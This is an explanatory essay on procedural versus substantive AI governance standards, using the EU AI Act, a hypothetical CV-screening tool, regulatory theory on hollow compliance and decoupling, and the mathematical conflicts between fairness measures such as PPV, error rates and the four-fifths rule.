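# AI governance standards that check procedure and leave values open

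## How a standard can check procedure without settling values

An AI governance standard sets out how an organisation should develop, test, document and oversee its AI systems. Specialist bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the European committees CEN and CENELEC publish these standards, and companies mostly follow them by choice. Legislators also write similar duties into law. The best-known example is the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers AI systems sold or used in the European Union and relies on standards for much of its technical detail.

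Many of these rules require a company to set criteria, keep records and submit to assessment, without specifying how much risk or unfairness it may accept. Supporters think this lets people with different values live under common rules, while critics think it lets companies do the paperwork without changing what they do.

### Two rules for a CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and picks candidates for interview. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and the software picks 200 of the men and 140 of the women. The selection rate, the share of a group's applicants that the software picks, is 20% for men and 14% for women, a gap of six percentage points.

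A regulator worried about bias in a selection tool could require the company to test for bias and record the result, or could cap the difference in selection rates at X points. Under the testing rule, a company that measures a six-point gap and records it has complied, and it would also have complied with a gap of thirty. Under a cap of five points, the company with the six-point gap must change the tool or stop selling it, while under a cap of ten it can leave the tool alone. Most of the disagreement would be about how large a gap to allow, which the testing rule does not specify.

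The testing rule is a *procedural requirement*. It requires someone to do, record or disclose something, and an outsider can check compliance without judging whether the result is good. The cap is a *substantive requirement* because it fixes the result. A ban on a particular use is also substantive.

A hybrid rule requires the company to choose its own limit, write it down before testing, and then test against it. The rule is still procedural, because the company picks the limit and the outsider checks only that it existed before the test and that the tool stayed within it. It is easy to mistake for a cap because there is a limit the tool can fail to meet.

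The testing rule still involves judgement. Whoever wrote it thought bias was worth looking for, and somebody has to decide which groups to compare. The rule is neutral only about how much bias is too much.

Procedural rules appeal to regulators partly because assessors can verify them. A requirement is verifiable when it has a stated criterion, the company can produce evidence that bears on that criterion, and a second assessor with the same evidence would reach the same finding. "Test selection rates by sex before release and keep the report" is easy to verify because an assessor can check for a dated report. Assessors would have more trouble with "The tool shall be fair", because two honest assessors can disagree about the same six-point gap in selection rates. One may call the tool unfair because the gap seems large, while the other calls it fair because the men in that pool had more experience.

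A numerical cap, though, is very easy to verify. Verifiability therefore explains why a rule-maker avoids words like "fair", but not why the rule-maker leaves out the number. Perhaps the drafters could not agree on a figure, no single figure suits every job, or those who could have set one preferred not to. A verified finding may also contain little information, since two assessors can agree that a test report exists even if the test covered only fifty CVs.

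### The European model since 1985

The AI Act follows a four-decade-old pattern of EU product law. European legislators had earlier tried to settle products' technical details in the legislation itself, which was slow. In 1985 they adopted the New Approach. The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, describes it as a system in which laws contain only "essential requirements" and European standards supply the technical detail. In 2008 the EU revised the scheme as the New Legislative Framework, with common rules for outside assessors, market surveillance and the CE mark that manufacturers put on their products.

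An essential requirement states a broad result but not the technical solution for achieving it. In the AI Act, the essential requirements are Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to give the technical detail for such requirements.

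According to the European Commission, the process that gives a harmonised standard legal weight begins when the Commission sends the standards bodies a request listing the subjects to cover. For the AI Act it listed ten, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and quality management. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend only as observers. Once the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission compares it with the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

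That last step creates the *presumption of conformity*. Under Article 40 of the Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, anyone who follows a standard referenced in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because a public authority that doubts the product has to disprove conformity. Companies may show compliance in some other way, but then they have to make the case themselves. If the standards bodies do not deliver a suitable standard, the European Commission's *Article 41* allows the Commission, under certain conditions, to write "common specifications" of its own.

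In older product areas the division of labour works well because the standard often supplies the number. A European standard for children's cots limits the gap between the bars. People don't have to agree on what is just to set that limit, because it follows from the size of a baby and everyone wants the baby to be safe. But the right X for the CV tool depends on what people think employers owe applicants, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

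Suppose a standard under the AI Act requires a provider to define its own limit and test against it, and the Commission accepts this as covering the legal requirement. A company with a lax limit would then be presumed to comply, and an authority that objected would have to show that the limit was wrong. Lawyers could argue about how far the words "to the extent that" protect the authority. Either way, leaving the number out of the standard would affect who has to prove what.

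### Where the AI Act fixes the result and where it does not

The Act sorts AI mainly by use. It bans some practices outright, sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for certain others, such as generators of synthetic images, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system. In the example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

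High-risk systems come in two groups. The first is AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU law already regulates and that need an outside assessment. The second is stand-alone systems for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names employment among those purposes, along with education and credit assessment, so the CV tool belongs to the second group.

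Article 5 of the AI Act contains the bans, and the legislators settled their substance themselves. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter on the article, describes this as a top-down approach to risk, because the legislators assessed the risk in advance instead of leaving that to others case by case. The full list appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Among other things, nobody may build a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping of images from the internet, or use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions or trade union membership. A screening tool that guessed from applicants' faces whether they belonged to a union would be illegal, however thoroughly it was documented.

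Some of the bans are less clear-cut. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm", and the ban on social scoring depends in part on whether the treatment that follows is "unjustified or disproportionate". Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, therefore notes that applying Article 5 requires case-by-case assessment. Writing a value judgment into a ban also doesn't guarantee enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the bans began to apply, found that no authority had yet announced any action under them.

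Article 9, on risk management, works quite differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the official online edition of the text, a provider must run a documented risk management system throughout the life of the product. Applied to the CV tool, this goes roughly as follows:

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. One is that the tool ranks women below equally good men.
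2. The provider estimates how serious these risks are, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and later updates the estimate with data from the market.
3. The provider takes measures, starting with design. It might remove a variable that penalises career breaks.
4. Whatever risk remains must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable".
5. Before release, the provider tests the tool against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.

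Step 4 doesn't specify who judges the risk or set a limit on it. The provider runs the system, so the provider judges first. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so the legislators could have expressed a limit in those terms but chose not to. Step 5 is the hybrid rule from the CV example. It requires thresholds, but the Act gives no values for them. One company could write down two points and another ten, and an outsider who checked only the documents would pass both.

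Article 9 still requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and the thresholds must be appropriate to the intended purpose. An authority could use either requirement against a company that accepted a ten-point gap when an easy fix would have cut it to three. But the authority would have no figure to cite, so it would have to argue from scratch that ten points was too many. Lawyers also disagree about whether "acceptable" lets a provider weigh the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents.

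Article 10, on data, comes closest to the testing rule. It requires providers to have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases, including those likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The AI Act sets no numerical threshold of its own. The substance comes from discrimination law, which binds the employer whatever the software company's file contains, so some values always apply to the CV tool.

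### What the 2026 amendment changed

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rules | Apply from | Date in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Two further bans in Article 5 | 2 December 2026 | none |
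| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems (the CV tool) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The legislators gave late standards as a main reason, along with unprepared national authorities. This is a drawback of the 1985 model whatever one thinks about neutrality. When legislators leave the detail to standards bodies, the law is awkward to enforce until the standards arrive.

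A system already on the market before the relevant date has to meet the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company that sells its first copy of the CV tool to a private employer in November 2027, and doesn't significantly change its design afterwards, can keep selling it without meeting those duties.

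The amendment also changed some duties, though not all in the same direction. The clearest shift towards procedure is in Article 4, on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. The duty used to point vaguely at a result and now covers only effort. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows that providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level" of literacy. They must now take measures "to support the development" of it, and the new text adds that they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual.

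Article 5, by contrast, gained new substance. It now also bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent or that produce child sexual abuse material. But the ban also contains an open-ended standard. If a system is not meant to produce such images but foreseeably could, the provider breaks the law only if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and somebody will have to decide what those are.

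The remaining changes to high-risk duties are smaller or depend on later decisions:

- Small and mid-sized companies may file simplified technical documentation, and must run quality management in proportion to their size.
- The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product makers can drop parts of Articles 9 to 15 because other EU law on the same product protects people at least as well.
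- Machinery leaves the Act's main regime. The Commission will write matching requirements into the machinery rules instead, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The legislators did not reword Article 9. The European Commission's online edition marks amended passages, and it marks none in that article. When the high-risk duties start to apply to the CV tool in December 2027, its provider will still be the first to decide what gap is acceptable.

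An employers' federation and a trade union that could never agree on the largest acceptable gap between men's and women's interview rates might both accept a rule that every provider must test for the gap, set a limit in advance and keep the results. The two sides would then at least have the same figures to argue over. But the rule might not reduce the gap. A provider could set a limit of ten percentage points, measure a gap of six every year and pass every assessment while women go on getting fewer interviews. This would be *hollow compliance*, in which a company meets every procedural requirement but the harm that the rule was meant to reduce continues unchanged.

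## The arguments for and against standards that take no side on values

Bargains like the one between the employers' federation and the trade union are common in law. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) argued that people in a legal dispute try to agree on the result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein sees this as a source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show each other respect.

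*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied the idea to AI policy. It argued that people who worry about present harms, such as biased software, and people who worry about far more capable future systems could back the same policy despite their disagreement. Both might want researchers to think about misuse before they publish, one camp because of misinformation and the other because of the open development of advanced AI. Stix and Maas held that such an agreement is appropriate only when the underlying dispute looks hard to resolve any time soon and the practical problem is urgent.

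They were not writing about standards bodies, but the extension is easy to make:

1. People disagree about how much risk or unfairness is acceptable, and no committee will settle that soon.
2. Companies are selling AI systems in the meantime, so some common rule is worth having now.
3. People on all sides can agree on practices such as testing and record-keeping, because the results are useful to each of them.
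4. A standard should therefore require the practices and leave the limit to somebody else.

Step 4 is the weakest. Sunstein's disputants agree on the result and leave the reasons open, whereas a testing rule leaves the result open as well. An agreement would be much closer to what Sunstein described if the federation accepted a cap of five points to reduce lawsuits and the union accepted the same cap as a step towards equal treatment. The theory supports a number with no agreed justification at least as well as it supports a standard with no number. A defender of neutral standards can reply that the test itself is the particular thing people agree on, and that they can return to the number once they have data. That seems reasonable, but it makes the agreement much smaller.

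Step 3 depends on how concrete the practice is. Stix and Maas warn that a careless agreement may settle on a phrase like "ensure responsible AI development" when people needed a certification scheme with specified tests. They call this the worst of both worlds because it discourages open argument about principles without producing a usable policy. They see even a concrete agreement as a stopgap, and think signing one too early may cut short the conversation that would have led both sides to something better.

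Step 1 can be wrong. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) recall in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* that the European Union's 52-member expert group on AI worked on its ethics guidelines for nine months without agreeing on any "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should permit. The published guidelines mention only "critical concerns". Yet legislators later wrote eight bans into Article 5 of the AI Act. An expert group's failure to agree on a value question is weak evidence that a parliament would fail too.

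If the argument from agreement is right, groups with opposed values should keep supporting a standard after its first hard cases, and the standard's duties should be specific. The argument would be weaker if drafts became vaguer as more interests joined the committee, or if people stopped discussing the numerical limits a standard leaves open because the standard existed.

### When it makes sense to require planning

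Another defence of procedural rules, made by Coglianese and Lazer (2003) in *Management-Based Regulation*, rests on the limits of what a regulator can find out rather than on disagreement about values. Telling firms which equipment or methods to use works when firms are similar and their technology is stable, and setting a required result works when the government can measure results cheaply. When neither condition holds, the firm knows far more than the regulator about what might go wrong, and the regulator may do better to make the firm study its own risks, write a plan and follow it.

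Their clearest example is meat. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't detect microbes, and laboratory results can arrive after perishable meat has left the plant. Since 1996 American rules have required each meat and poultry plant to identify the points in its process where it can control contamination, set its own limit for each point, and keep records. Article 9 of the AI Act, with its "prior defined" thresholds, has much the same design.

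AI developers differ from one another, but whether their results are hard to measure depends on the product. Anyone with the CV tool's output can count how many men and women it picked, so by Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning a cap is workable there and the case for a purely procedural rule is weak. That case is much stronger where the feared failure is rare or has never happened, because there is little to count.

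Coglianese and Lazer also take the public goal as given. Nobody in the meat example favours contamination, and the only open question is how to prevent it. Their argument supports letting the firm choose the method, but not letting it decide how much harm is acceptable. People who cite it in defence of value-neutral standards are applying it too broadly.

The more useful part of the article for this dispute is a small model of the firm's incentives. The firm first decides whether to study the problem, at a known cost, and then learns what it would gain or lose by acting on the study. That gives four situations:

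| Does studying the problem look worthwhile to the firm? | Does fixing it pay, once the firm has studied it? | What the regulator must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | The study |
| Yes | No | The fix |
| No | No | Both |

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on the situation in the second row. It requires firms to write a plan for using fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to carry it out. Even so, about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because wasted chemicals cost money. Coglianese and Lazer think the situation in the last row is the most common.

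In an example with invented numbers, closing the CV tool's six-point gap would cost the provider €300,000 and bring in €100,000 from new customers, a net loss of €200,000. If the authority penalises only missing tests, the provider will submit a test report and leave the gap. If the authority also penalises unfixed gaps, the expected penalty has to exceed €200,000 to make closing the gap worthwhile. A €2 million fine with a one-in-twenty chance of detection is an expected penalty of only €100,000, so the provider would still rather take the risk.

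Enforcing only the fix can instead discourage firms from looking for improvements. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm with a 10% chance of discovering a change that saves it $1 million, an expected gain of $100,000. If the firm also has a 10% chance of discovering something that the regulator will force it to do at a cost of $2 million, the expected loss of $200,000 outweighs the gain, and the firm is better off not looking.

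So the regulator usually has to enforce both and be able to judge whether the plan is any good. If it can't, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to carry out whichever plans cost them least. When a provider sets its own threshold, the cheapest plan is one with a lax threshold, and the provider can avoid penalties for noncompliance by following it.

Early experience with food safety was not encouraging. The US Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year, and on about half of those visits the product line the inspector had come to see was not running, leaving the inspector only the paperwork to check. After three years, most processors still had plans that broke the rule. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound, which they lacked the expertise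 to assess. These figures are old and come from another industry, but it's hard to see why the authorities that will supervise AI would find the expertise easier to come by.

The model implies that procedural rules will change behaviour where the fix is cheap, but will change little where it is expensive unless someone competent examines the plan's content. Evidence that companies under a planning-only rule routinely made costly changes, or left many profitable fixes undone, would count against the model. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that management-based strategies can help but are unlikely to work well or reliably enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

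### Disclosure, with the judgement left to others

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, accept that standards bodies should not decide value questions, but they also reject the usual alternative. They use the term "hard normative questions" for choices such as how to interpret equality or how much of one interest to give up for another. They see three ways for a standards body to deal with these questions.

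A standards body could answer questions about values itself, but its members are mostly technical experts, industry has a lot of influence among them, and nobody elected them. It could instead borrow answers from laws and treaties. Laux and colleagues show that ISO has tended to do this, and that it works badly when there is little agreement to borrow. ISO 26000, a standard on companies' social responsibility, was first planned as a certifiable standard. An advisory group with members from business, labour and civil society objected that ISO lacked the authority to set social obligations, and ISO published the text as guidance only. ISO still warns that any offer to certify a company against it misrepresents the document.

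That precedent is a problem for defenders of neutral AI standards. ISO decided against certification when it faced an unsettled value question, but the AI Act can't do the same because it needs standards that someone can assess products against. Laux and colleagues fear that certificates based on neutral standards will give an appearance of safety and consensus where neither exists. Providers would decide the value question themselves, and they have a commercial interest in the answer.

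Laux and colleagues propose "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would fix a minimum set of tests, documents and public reports, and the provider would have to give the results to the people affected or to whoever can legitimately decide locally. The standard would still set no limit on the results. For the CV tool, every provider would run the same tests and publish the selection rates in the same form, and an employer, perhaps with its staff representatives, would decide whether a six-point gap was tolerable for the job. This goes further than the documentation duties in the draft Act they were discussing.

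Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas (2024) hold in *Governing Through Standards* that standards always carry values and so cannot be neutral. As a compromise, they suggest a minimum set of agreed values, with room for each jurisdiction to configure the rest. The difficulty is that people would have to negotiate the minimum too.

Disclosure has two weaknesses. First, someone has to choose which tests everyone must run, and any choice of bias measure favours some ideas of fairness over others. Second, readers need the time, skill and power to act on the results. An employer who bought the tool to save money may not care about the gap, and the applicants, who do care, can't refuse the software. If Laux and colleagues are right, published results should lead buyers to switch products, staff representatives to object or regulators to open cases. Complete and comparable reports that never changed a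 purchase would be strong evidence against them.

### Organisations that learn to pass the check

Critics of neutral standards mostly draw on older work about accounting and employment law. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that when audits spread, organisations reshape themselves to be auditable, producing the records, targets and control systems that an auditor needs. The auditor then examines the control system, since examining the work itself would take too long and require too much expertise. This gives everyone some reassurance, whether or not the work has improved. Staff may treat the audit as a ritual and carry on as before, or take it so seriously that they drop valuable work that leaves no record.

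A company that sells the CV tool might therefore hire compliance staff, create a fairness committee and write minutes of its meetings, while its engineers spend less time asking rejected applicants what went wrong, because no assessor asks for evidence of that work. Power's argument implies that audit work grows whether or not results improve, and that effort shifts towards whatever an assessor can check. The argument would be much weaker if audited companies regularly delayed or changed products because of audit findings, and then got better results than similar unaudited companies.

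In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman used a survey of 346 American organisations to study how they had responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned employment discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do. They created equal-opportunity offices and written procedures, which showed outsiders that they were taking the law seriously. As more employers did so, these structures came to define compliance. Edelman and colleagues later described how judges came to treat the existence of such structures as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether they worked.

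The AI Act raises a similar concern. The phrase "judged to be acceptable" in Article 9 is about as vague as anything in American employment law, and companies will respond to it by setting up committees and keeping files. The process Edelman described may even happen faster under the Act. American judges took decades to start deferring to employers' own structures, whereas the presumption of conformity gives a harmonised standard legal weight as soon as the Commission publishes its reference.

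Defenders reply that courts and authorities can make vague law more specific case by case, and that a provider's written limit gives them something to work on. Symbolic offices can also be useful, since a fairness officer may actually want the tool to be fair and now has a title and access to the test results. Edelman's theory would look much weaker for AI if authorities began to reject well-documented systems because the provider's limit was too lax. Decisions that cite the existence of a risk file without discussing its contents would support the theory.

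### Two kinds of decoupling

The common criticism that companies "only do it on paper" conflates two different failures, which the organisational sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). *Policy-practice decoupling* is a gap between an organisation's written policy and what its people do. *Means-ends decoupling* is a gap between a practice that people do follow and the goal it should serve. They argued that means-ends decoupling was becoming more common, because outside monitoring makes it harder for organisations to ignore their own policies but doesn't make those policies effective.

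The CV company's policy requires a bias test before each release, but its engineers skip the test under deadline pressure, an example of policy-practice decoupling. An assessor who asks for the dated test report will find that there isn't one. But a company could forge the report, and an assessor who checks only a sample of releases may miss the untested one.

Means-ends decoupling is a form of hollow compliance in which a company does everything a rule requires but gets no closer to the rule's goal. The engineers run the test before every release, and the tool passes because its gap of six points is within the ten-point limit. More assessors or stricter checks of the same kind would not reveal the problem, since the company has followed the rule.

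Defenders of neutral standards can reply that, although the assessor may have no ground to object, the company's file now records a six-point gap for every release, and anyone who reads it can see that nothing has improved. A procedural standard may therefore produce evidence that it isn't working, provided that it requires a real measurement and that someone outside the company sees the result. This is probably the best argument for adding public disclosure to a neutral standard, and it applies whatever one thinks of the rest of Laux and colleagues' proposal.

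### Rules that cover too much and too little

More recently, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) objected in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a Queen Mary University of London study with funding from Microsoft, that the AI Act's detailed processes turn compliance into a yes-or-no exercise. Whether following these processes makes a system safer depends on how well the people who wrote them predicted which ones would prevent harm.

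Reed and colleagues then argue that the list will inevitably cover both too much and too little. It locks in requirements that may suit a bank's credit scoring but make no sense for a platform's content moderation, and it leaves out risks that nobody anticipated in 2024. Their example is deepfakes, which don't fit neatly into the high-risk categories and so escape the Act's heaviest duties. Legislators have since closed part of that gap with a substantive rule, the new ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent.

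The complaint about covering too much is about detail, since a rule can leave values open and still prescribe procedure minutely. Coglianese and Lazer had already described the trade-off. If the planning requirements are loose, inspectors can't enforce them without being arbitrary, and some will read the ambiguity in the firm's favour. If the requirements are tight, the firm loses the flexibility that justified the approach. Article 9 is fairly loose, so it fits a bank and a platform equally well but is hard to enforce against either.

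Substantive rules can also cover too little. A cap on selection-rate gaps, for example, would not have covered deepfakes. A general duty to look for foreseeable risks might identify a new one, if the provider looks honestly.

Reed and colleagues argue that a firm that monitors its AI closely creates a record of what it knew, and with it a duty to intervene, while a firm that monitors as little as possible can plausibly plead ignorance. This is close to the 2003 model, in which a firm avoids studying a problem for fear of having to fix it. Reed and colleagues add that AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, are even harder to govern. The people who are supposed to oversee an agent often can't tell why it acted, so their oversight may be only for show.

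Their study also supports the defenders of procedure on one point. Data protection law and British financial regulation nominally require firms to achieve outcomes, whatever the reason for a failure. In practice, regulators issue guidance, and their enforcement policies suggest that a firm that followed it will often only have to correct its practices for the future. Reed and colleagues judge that the real standard becomes something like due diligence. If outcome rules replaced procedural rules for AI, they would probably also drift toward procedure to some extent.

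### Where the two sides expect different things

Many of the facts that companies and regulators like to report don't help decide between these positions, because both sides expect a lot of risk files, fairness committees and certificates. Power and Edelman expect companies to produce them because they are cheap and visible, while a supporter of neutral standards expects them as a sign that the rule is working.

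The two sides disagree about what happens after a tool tests badly. Supporters expect some providers to fix the tool once they know, and others to fix it when buyers or regulators see the result. They also expect people to settle on limits over time because they have comparable data. Critics expect providers to record the gap, loosen the limit or test less. The most useful evidence would therefore be how limits change over time, and which products companies changed, delayed or withdrew because of a result. If limits tighten as data accumulates, Stix and Maas's stopgap was worth having. If they stay where the first providers put them, the agreement has probably done the harm Stix and Maas feared by ending the argument too soon.

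Theory is not enough to predict which of these will be more common. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the outcome depends on whether a fix costs the firm more than it brings in, which varies by product. Whether disclosure works depends on who reads the reports. Edelman's account depends on judges and officials, who have not yet had a case under most of the AI Act. Even good data would need careful interpretation, because the first companies to adopt a voluntary standard were probably careful already. A low rate of harm among them would be weak evidence for the standard without a comparison with the same companies before adoption, or with similar companies that never adopted it.

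## Why choosing a bias measure is already a value choice

Whether a hiring tool tests badly for bias depends on the measure. Statisticians compare the treatment of two groups in several ways, and the same CV tool can pass by one measure and fail by another even when all the calculations are correct. Supporters and critics of neutral standards both assume, however, that people can tell when a tool has tested badly.

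### One tool, three correct findings

Imagine a smaller pool for the CV tool, 100 men and 100 women, and suppose for now that everyone agrees which of them could do the job. Four quantities describe how the tool treats a group:

- p, the *base rate*, is the share of applicants who are qualified.
- PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of those selected who are qualified.
- FNR, the *false negative rate*, is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects.
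- FPR, the *false positive rate*, is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these quantities always satisfy one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate follows from the share of applicants who are qualified (p), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV). Out of 100 applicants, 100 × p are qualified, and the tool selects a share 1 − FNR of them. For each qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people, or one for every four qualified people at a PPV of 80%. Dividing the number of unqualified people selected by the 100 × (1 − p) unqualified applicants gives the false positive rate.

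Now suppose the tool has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in both groups, and 50 of the men but 20 of the women are qualified. The tool selects 40 qualified men and 10 unqualified ones, so its false positive rate for men is 10 out of 50, or 20%. It selects 16 qualified women and 4 unqualified ones, so its false positive rate for women is 4 out of 80, or 5%. The equation gives the same rates, 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for men and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for women.

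An assessor who compares PPV and FNR will pass this tool, because both are equal for men and women. One who compares false positive rates will fail it, because an unqualified man is four times as likely to get an interview as an unqualified woman. A third assessor might use the *impact ratio*, the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's. Here it is 20% divided by 50%, or 0.4. Under the American *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb for hiring, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign that the procedure may discriminate.

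All three are right, and their checks can be verified. But each measure suits a different idea of what applicants are owed. Equal PPV means that shortlisted women and men are equally likely to be qualified. Equal FNR means that qualified women and men have the same chance of being shortlisted. Equal false positive rates matter to people who object to unqualified men getting more benefit of the doubt than unqualified women. The impact ratio appeals to people who think the gap in qualifications is partly the result of past unfairness and don't want employers to pass it on.

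Whether a tool passes can also depend on whether its selection rates are compared by difference or by ratio. The original CV tool selected 20% of men and 14% of women. The six-point gap would pass under a cap of ten percentage points, but the impact ratio is 0.7, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. If a tool selected 80% of men and 74% of women, the gap would be the same, but the ratio would be about 0.93 and the tool would pass both tests.

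### Why a better tool doesn't remove the conflict

The provider might try to fix the tool so that it passes everything. The table shows three attempts, with the figure for men first in each cell.

| Version of the tool | Selected | PPV | FNR | FPR | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 / 20 | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 5% | 0.40 |
| Equal error rates | 50 / 32 | 80% / 50% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 0.64 |
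| Equal PPV and selection rates | 20 / 20 | 80% / 80% | 68% / 20% | 8% / 5% | 1.00 |
| No errors at all | 50 / 20 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.40 |

With equal error rates, half the women on the shortlist are unqualified, compared with a fifth of the men. With equal PPV and selection rates, the tool rejects 34 of the 50 qualified men. A tool that never makes a mistake, shown in the last row, has the same impact ratio as the original, because the ratio takes no account of who is qualified. Better engineering may therefore not settle which measure to use.

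In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the program had equal PPV for both groups. In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so by her equation a program with equal PPV had to have unequal error rates.

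She also describes the developer's options, which are to accept unequal false negative rates, unequal false positive rates or unequal PPV. To keep PPV equal and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She thinks unequal PPV may be the best option in some cases, and that a developer could produce it by setting different cut-offs for the two groups. In hiring, that would mean rejecting a man and interviewing a woman with the same score, which many people would call unfair for a different reason.

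Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability. Applied to hiring, their three conditions are:

1. Among people with a score of 70%, about 70% are qualified, for men and women separately, and likewise for every other score.
2. Unqualified men and unqualified women have the same average score.
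3. Qualified men and qualified women have the same average score.

All three fairness conditions can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so human recruiters face the same limit. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to give up.

They also proved an approximate version, in which the conditions can all nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. For example, if 45 of the 100 women were qualified instead of 20, with PPV and FNR as before, their false positive rate would be about 16% against 20% for men, and the impact ratio would be 0.9. A standard that allowed a difference of five points would pass the tool on every measure. So the choice of measure matters most where the groups differ most in whatever the employer counts as qualified,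 and people are likely to dispute those cases.

Two popular remedies don't help much. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) explains that removing sex from the data leaves the pattern in place. In hiring, admissions and lending, it says, groups with higher average outcomes typically get higher false positive rates, while groups with lower averages get higher false negative rates. The paper proposes gathering more information about applicants. Better information brings a tool closer to perfect prediction, which eases the conflict between PPV and error rates, but it need not improve the impact ratio, as the last row of the table shows.

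### Who counts as qualified

So far everyone has agreed on which applicants could do the job, but in practice the provider has to define "qualified", perhaps as a good rating from a manager after a year. Suppose 40 of the women could do the job well, but managers gave good ratings to only 20 of them. The tool selects 16 of those 20 and 4 other women. The company's file shows a false negative rate of 20%, but the tool has rejected at least half of the women who could do the job well.

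Chouldechova notes a similar weakness in her own data, which count people the police caught rather than people who reoffended. Employers have a further problem because they rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

Auditors can calculate the impact ratio from the numbers of applicants and people selected, without defining "qualified". This makes it the easiest of these measures to verify, which is probably part of why it is popular with rule-makers. New York City's audit law for hiring tools, for example, relies on it. But a rule-maker who picks it because it is easy to verify has still chosen one idea of fairness over the others.

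The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. According to the department, they pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination, presumably because the simplest way to raise a low ratio is to select people by group. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026. Title VII still requires an employer to justify a procedure once a plaintiff shows that it has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages one group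 more than another.

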